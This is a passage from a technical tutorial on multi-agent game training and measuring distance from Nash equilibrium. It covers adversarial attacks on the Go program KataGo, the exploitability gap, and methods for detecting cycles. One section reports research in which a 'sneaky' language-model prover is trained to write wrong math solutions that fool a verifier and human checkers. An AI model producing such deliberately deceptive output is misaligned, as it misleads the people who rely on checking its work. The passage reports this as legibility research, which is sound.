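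They also trained the method on an eleven-a-side football simulation. It won over 94% of its matches against both the hardest built-in team and Tikick, an earlier learned team, by an average of at least 2.7 goals. The game was too complex for them to estimate how much an opponent trained specifically to beat it could gain, so these results show that the method is strong against particular opponents but don't show how close it is to equilibrium.

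### Go programs and their attackers

The Go program KataGo has been through several rounds of attack and defence, in which researchers trained an adversary to beat a frozen version of KataGo and its developers later added positions from such attacks to its training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that exploited KataGo's mistakes around ring-shaped groups of stones. After KataGo had trained on such positions, this adversary lost all 50 games against a version that examined 32 positions per move. The adversary began to win again after further training against the new KataGo.

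*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained adversary won 47% of games against KataGo's May 2023 version, even though KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The December 2023 version had received more than twice as much training against the ring attack, but a new adversary still beat it in 91% of games at 512 positions per move by repeatedly getting KataGo to give away two stones. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched more. A human expert could reproduce the attacks. The paper also describes training a defender and its attackers in repeated rounds, after which the final defender still lost to a freshly trained adversary.

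This pattern is not inevitable in Go, a zero-sum game in which players move in turn and see the whole board. Such a game has a deterministic equilibrium in which each side plays well from every position. KataGo's later losses probably occurred because each round of training improved its play in the positions that one attack had reached but left weaknesses in others. Forgetting is not the main explanation, since KataGo's defences held against the original adversary.

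With more defensive training, finding new attacks might eventually take too much computation. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* raised this possibility because retraining the adversary took more computation per win than attacking an undefended KataGo had. The 91% result shows that doubling the defensive training was not enough.

### Language models trained in turns

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner et al., 2024) applied a similar alternation to language models solving school mathematics problems. A small verifier learned to judge whether solutions were correct. Larger provers then learned to write solutions that the verifier would accept. A helpful prover earned reward when those solutions were correct, and a sneaky prover when they were wrong. The verifier then trained again.

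Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, but less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's. The verifier and the helpful prover have partly shared interests, while the sneaky prover opposes both, so neither the potential argument nor the zero-sum theorems guarantee that such training converges. Improvement from round to round shows that the training was useful, but it does not bound how much a new prover could gain against the final verifier.

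## Checking whether the result is an equilibrium

To check whether a pair of policies (π₁, π₂) is an equilibrium, one can compute its Nash gap. From a starting state s, the gap is

G(s) = [ max_π₁′ V₁(s; π₁′, π₂) − V₁(s; π₁, π₂) ] + [ max_π₂′ V₂(s; π₁, π₂′) − V₂(s; π₁, π₂) ]

Neither bracket can be negative, because each maximum is taken over a set of policies that includes the current one. If the sum is zero from every state, the pair is an equilibrium.

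Right after population 1 makes an exact best response, the first bracket is zero, so only population 2's possible gain needs checking. Population 2 computes its best response on the next turn anyway, so recording the mover's gain on every turn gives the gap of each pair with almost no extra computation. If each response may fall short of the best by up to ε, the gap is at most the recorded gain plus 2ε. This shortcut doesn't work for averaged policies, gradient steps or simultaneous updates, because both populations may then be able to gain.

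In a zero-sum game the two players' current values cancel, so the gap is what player 1 could earn with a best response minus what player 2 could limit player 1 to with a best response. In Garrido-Merchán's two-state example, where player 1 earned 6.71 against a poor opponent, player 1's best response earns 13.29 and player 2's best response limits player 1 to −1.26, so the gap is 13.29 − (−1.26) = 14.55.

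Papers report the players' gains in different ways. Becker and Sunberg (2025), in *Simultaneous AlphaZero*, call the sum of the gains NashConv. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, divide the sum by the number of players and call the result exploitability. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) divides the larger of the two gains by the payoff range. For the two-state example, the sum is 14.55, the sum divided by the number of players is 7.28, and the larger gain is 7.97 before it is divided by the payoff range.

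### States that play does not reach

A gap measured from one starting state can be zero even if a policy is bad in states that play never reaches from there. In the token game, suppose player 1 always keeps the token and player 2 always sends it. The gap is zero from state 1, because player 2 never gets the token and its policy makes no difference. From state 2, player 2 could gain 4 by keeping the token.

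*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-state game in which this matters for policies copied from equilibrium play. Player 2 chooses between a state worth 0 to player 1 and a version of matching pennies worth 1 to player 1. In equilibrium, player 2 always avoids matching pennies, so the data contain no examples of it. Suppose player 1 earns 3 there for matching and −1 otherwise, and player 1's copied policy always plays heads. Player 2 can then enter that state and play tails, leaving player 1 with −1. Watching the two policies play each other would never reveal this, but training a response from every state would.

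### Gaps estimated with learned responses

A learned response cannot truly earn more than the best response, so its gain is a lower bound on the possible gain. A clearly positive gain therefore shows that a pair is not an equilibrium. Ding, for example, trained opponents against policies from several two-player methods, including policy-space response oracles, and the opponents eventually beat all of these policies. A gain near zero is much weaker evidence that a pair is an equilibrium, because the learner may have failed to find a better response.

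Timbers and colleagues tested how much of the true gap a learned response finds. In a simplified version of no-limit Texas hold'em, they compared their method, a tree search guided by a learned network, with a search designed for poker.

| Fixed policy | Exact gap | Found by learned search | Found by poker search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 2.33 | 69% | 99.1% |
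| Plays at random | 8.80 | 98.9% | 64.6% |

The poker search assumes that nobody will raise or fold later in the hand, which is correct against a policy that always calls but misleading against random play. Running both methods and taking the larger gain would have found at least 98% of the gap in every row.

A response can also fail completely. In chess, the learned search beat an AlphaZero-style program trained for 50,000 batches, but not versions trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the search never won a game against the stronger versions and so had nothing to learn from. They suggest starting the response from networks trained on the program's self-play games. A response that starts from the current policy can also get stuck, as in the team version of rock-paper-scissors, so it is worth trying several starting points.

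In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) give a useful protocol for card and board games too large for exact responses. They froze each trained pair, trained ten responses for each side with different random seeds, and evaluated each response over 100,000 games. They then added the largest values for the two sides. For their method on 13-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, the resulting gap was 0.168, but averaging over the ten responses would have given only 0.093. On two of the ten training runs, the averaged responses did worse than the policy they were meant to improve on. This means the training budget was too small, because a true best response cannot do worse than the policy it replaces.

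Using different learning methods can also help. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) takes the best of three responses, two trained by different policy-gradient methods and one that looks one step ahead. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trains a separate response for each seat at a game of liar's poker, because a policy may be weak in only one seat. With any method, the budget should grow until the gain stops rising. The chosen response should then be evaluated on new games, because its estimated gain may otherwise exceed the true maximum.

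Estimating the gap can take longer than training. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026), a training run on sequential games took less than 4 hours, but estimating the gap took up to 12. When the game is small enough, computing an exact response is much faster than learning one. In Leduc poker, a game with six cards, Timbers and colleagues needed 150 seconds to learn a response and 30 microseconds to compute one exactly.

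Matches between trained policies take less compute but don't measure the gap. In the same game, a near-equilibrium policy beat a weaker learned one by 0.72 per game, about 30% of what the best response would have won. An equilibrium policy is hard to exploit, but it isn't optimized to exploit its opponent's mistakes.

### A bound from the Bellman residual

In a zero-sum game with a known model, the Bellman residual gives an upper bound on the gap without any best responses. For estimated values V, let ψ be the largest absolute difference between T\*V and V in any state. Badger and colleagues prove that if both players adopt optimal actions in the one-shot games formed from V, neither can gain more than

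2γψ/(1 − γ)

by changing policy.

The proof also shows that the bound applies to the sum of the two players' gains. If player 1 responds to player 2's policy, it cannot improve on T\*V in the first step, but each later step can add up to ψ before discounting. These additions total at most γψ + γ²ψ + … = γψ/(1 − γ). Player 2 can lower the payoff by at most the same amount, so the gap is at most 2γψ/(1 − γ).

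The bound becomes loose as γ approaches 1. Suppose matching pennies is repeated forever and the estimated value is too high by 0.01/(1 − γ), so the residual is 0.01. The error adds the same amount to every payoff in the one-shot game, so both players still choose heads and tails equally often, and the true gap is zero.

| γ | Bound when ψ = 0.01 | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 0 |
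| 0.999 | 19.98 | 0 |

A tighter bound replaces 2ψ with the difference between the largest and smallest values of T\*V − V across states, counting the end of the game as a state where T\*V − V is zero. In this example the tighter bound is zero, which is correct. Computing two exact best responses gives the gap itself, so that is the better final check when the bound is above the tolerance.

The bound applies only to the policies that solve the one-shot games for V. It does not cover the last pair of policies produced by plain alternation, or general-sum games.

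### How a cycle appears in the records

In the token game, alternating best response cycles through four pairs. The gaps below are measured in the state where each player makes its choice.

| Current pair | Player who can gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both send | Player 1 | 4 |
| Player 1 keeps, player 2 sends | Player 2 | 4 |
| Both keep | Player 1 | 5 |
| Player 1 sends, player 2 keeps | Player 2 | 1.14 |

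A single check at the fourth pair would suggest that the run had nearly converged, but one turn later the gap is 4 again. The whole sequence of gaps is therefore much more informative than the last or smallest one. However, a rise in the gap doesn't prove that there is a cycle, since the gap can also rise and fall on the way to an equilibrium in a potential game.

With exact responses, a run has entered a cycle once a pair recurs with the same population to move. One can detect this by saving a single pair, comparing each later pair with it, and replacing it with the current pair after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on turns. If the run cycles, the saved pair eventually lies on the cycle and stays in place long enough for the run to return to it.

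Value-based methods can compare values instead. Zinkevich and colleagues ran value iteration for 1,000 rounds and counted it as converged if the last two value functions differed by at most 0.0001 in every state. Otherwise they looked for a cycle of up to 100 rounds, requiring a match at every point of the cycle. They proved that in value iteration, if the last two value functions differ by d, any player can gain at most dγ/(1 − γ) by deviating, which is 0.0003 at their γ of ¾.

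This guarantee doesn't hold for procedures that take small steps, such as fictitious play, so a small change has to be compared with the step size. In the zero-sum schemes, a residual that stops shrinking is another warning.

### Playing saved policies against each other

The results of neural policies against each other can repeat even though the policies themselves rarely repeat exactly. The table shows player 1's payoffs when alternating best response runs on rock-paper-scissors and player 2 starts with rock. Rows and columns list each player's policies in the order they appeared.

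| | Rock | Scissors | Paper | Rock again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rock | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Scissors | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Paper again | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

Each of player 1's policies beats the opponent it was trained against and loses to the next one. Player 1 therefore appears to make perfect progress when measured against the latest opponent, but the average over the first three columns is zero in every row. In a run that was actually improving, later policies would also do well against earlier opponents.

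*ShuttleArena* (2026) used a table of this kind for simulated badminton players. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but there were exceptions that an average score would have hidden. The table also gives a quick lower bound on the gap, because any saved policy that does better than the current one against the current opponent is a possible deviation, but it cannot reveal a weakness that no saved policy exploits.

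Pairing policies from independent runs tests whether they are compatible, which is a separate question from whether each run reached an equilibrium. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compared driving agents paired with copies from their own training run and with agents from other runs, and found similar results. In the harbour game, by contrast, one run may settle on North and another on South, and a fleet from one run then earns nothing with buyers from the other. In a zero-sum game, equilibrium policies from different runs can be combined without changing the value, so if mixed pairs get a clearly different payoff, at least one run has not reached equilibrium.

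### Choosing a remedy

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| The gap is within tolerance from every state | Stop. If several equilibria are possible, restart and compare their payoffs. |
| Policies cycle in a zero-sum game with a known model | Use Hoffman–Karp or a scheme with a residual check. |
| Policies cycle in a zero-sum game with learned responses | Train against past policies and use their average, or slow one side and keep that side's policy. |
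| Simultaneous updates cycle although interests are shared | Let the populations take turns, or add inertia. |
| Policies cycle in a general-sum game | Restart elsewhere and let the other population move first. If every run cycles, consider a cyclic or correlated solution. |
| Policies keep changing for small estimated gains | Train responses for longer and ignore gains within the error. |

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a way to spend fewer games on weak opponents when training against past policies. The method weights each opponent by x(1 − x), where x is the learner's win rate against it, so an opponent the learner beats 95% of the time gets about a fifth of the weight of an evenly matched one. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve programs for the game Core War, training each against all its predecessors.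 Over many rounds, the programs did better against human-written ones they had never faced. This is good evidence of broader skill, but it doesn't measure the gap to equilibrium.

After any remedy, the check has to be run on the policies that will be used. In the token game, averaging over the cycle gives two players who each send half the time. Each could gain 0.5 by always keeping, so the gap is 1. This is slightly smaller than the gap for the best pair in the cycle, but still far from an equilibrium. Restarting doesn't help in this game either.

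The best-response cycle is not a cyclic solution, although one would be possible there. We can test a sequence of policies by adding the step number to the state and computing each player's best response. If the players follow the four pairs in order, one per step of play, player 2 sends at steps 1 and 2 and keeps at steps 3 and 4. The sequence has player 1 keep at step 2, which is worth at most 4.56, but sending then would be worth 5.76 because player 2 would hold the token for both of its keeping steps. The five-step sequence from value iteration passes this test.

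A correlated solution is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying a recommendation, and it requires the two populations to share a signal. Garrido-Merchán argues that Nash equilibrium is a poor target for learning in general-sum games even apart from the difficulty of computing it, which is a reason to consider alternatives such as correlated solutions even when a Nash equilibrium can be computed.

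### What to report

Readers need each side's gain separately, the definition of the gap, the starting states, and the scale of the payoffs. They can't tell whether a gap of 0.5 is large unless they know whether a typical total payoff is 1 or 100. For an alternating run, they also need the order of moves, the rule for breaking ties, and the gains over enough consecutive turns to show any cycle.

If the responses were learned, the report should call the gap a lower bound and give the learning method, number of seeds, starting policies, training budget and number of evaluation games. Holeček and Lisý warn that estimates made with different budgets are not comparable with each other or with exact gaps. If the final pair was chosen for having the smallest estimated gap, it needs a new search for better responses with a larger budget, because this choice favours pairs whose responses happened to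 train badly.

Results from several independent runs should include any runs that failed to settle, along with the table of saved policies if there is one. Publishing the final policies as well lets others train responses against them, and a single better response would raise the lower bound.
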